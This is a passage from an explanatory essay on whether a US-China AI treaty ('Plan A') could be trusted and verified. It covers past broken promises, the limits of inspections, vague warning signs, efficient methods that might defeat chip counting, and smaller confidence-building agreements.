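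Americans have their own reasons to doubt that China would keep a deal. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. American security companies saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Friedman thinks the Chinese system is badly suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure of work linked to the military. Xi is also 73, so a long agreement could well outlast him, and a new leader may take a different view of it.

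Better inspections would solve only part of this. They can detect that a country has broken a rule, but as Friedman points out, they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule once its power has grown. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the critic of Plan A gives the example of China's economy coming to depend less on AI chips than America's. China could then gain by starting the mutual destruction of data centres that the plan uses to deter cheating. An unstable American president might also start it for reasons unrelated to AI.

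The critic also thinks the warning signs would be too vague. When radar detects a missile launch, both sides know what it means, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagreed. In the plan's own scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. The critic would prefer something like the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes. But the United States has blocked new judges for its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a formal procedure may also fail when a powerful member objects to it.

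New technology could undermine the deal too. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagines researchers discovering a method so efficient that a government could build superintelligence with a small, hidden stock of chips. If both governments knew the method, each could use it without the other finding out, so counting chips would no longer reassure anyone.

Supporters of Plan A see all this as a reason to hurry. Alexander wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft might have to hold for decades, which would require governments to be much more reliable than Plan A's supporters expect.

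If agreements are this fragile, a cap would probably not make China permanently inferior. China could leave a freeze whenever it expected to do better in a race. But leaving would become harder over time if its chip factories had spent years making only replacements, or if the treaty took away the chips of any country that left. The United States could also leave at the time that best suited it. China therefore has more reason to fear being in a weak position when the deal ends than being bound by it forever.

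Smaller agreements could show whether the two governments keep their word. The Indian Express suggests three that seem feasible: telling each other about serious AI accidents, agreeing on how to test dangerous models, and checking the identity of people who use the most capable models. If either government hid a serious accident from the other, its promises about chips would be hard to believe. A good record would be weaker evidence that it would keep those promises, because a government gives up much less by reporting an accident than by stopping data centre construction.
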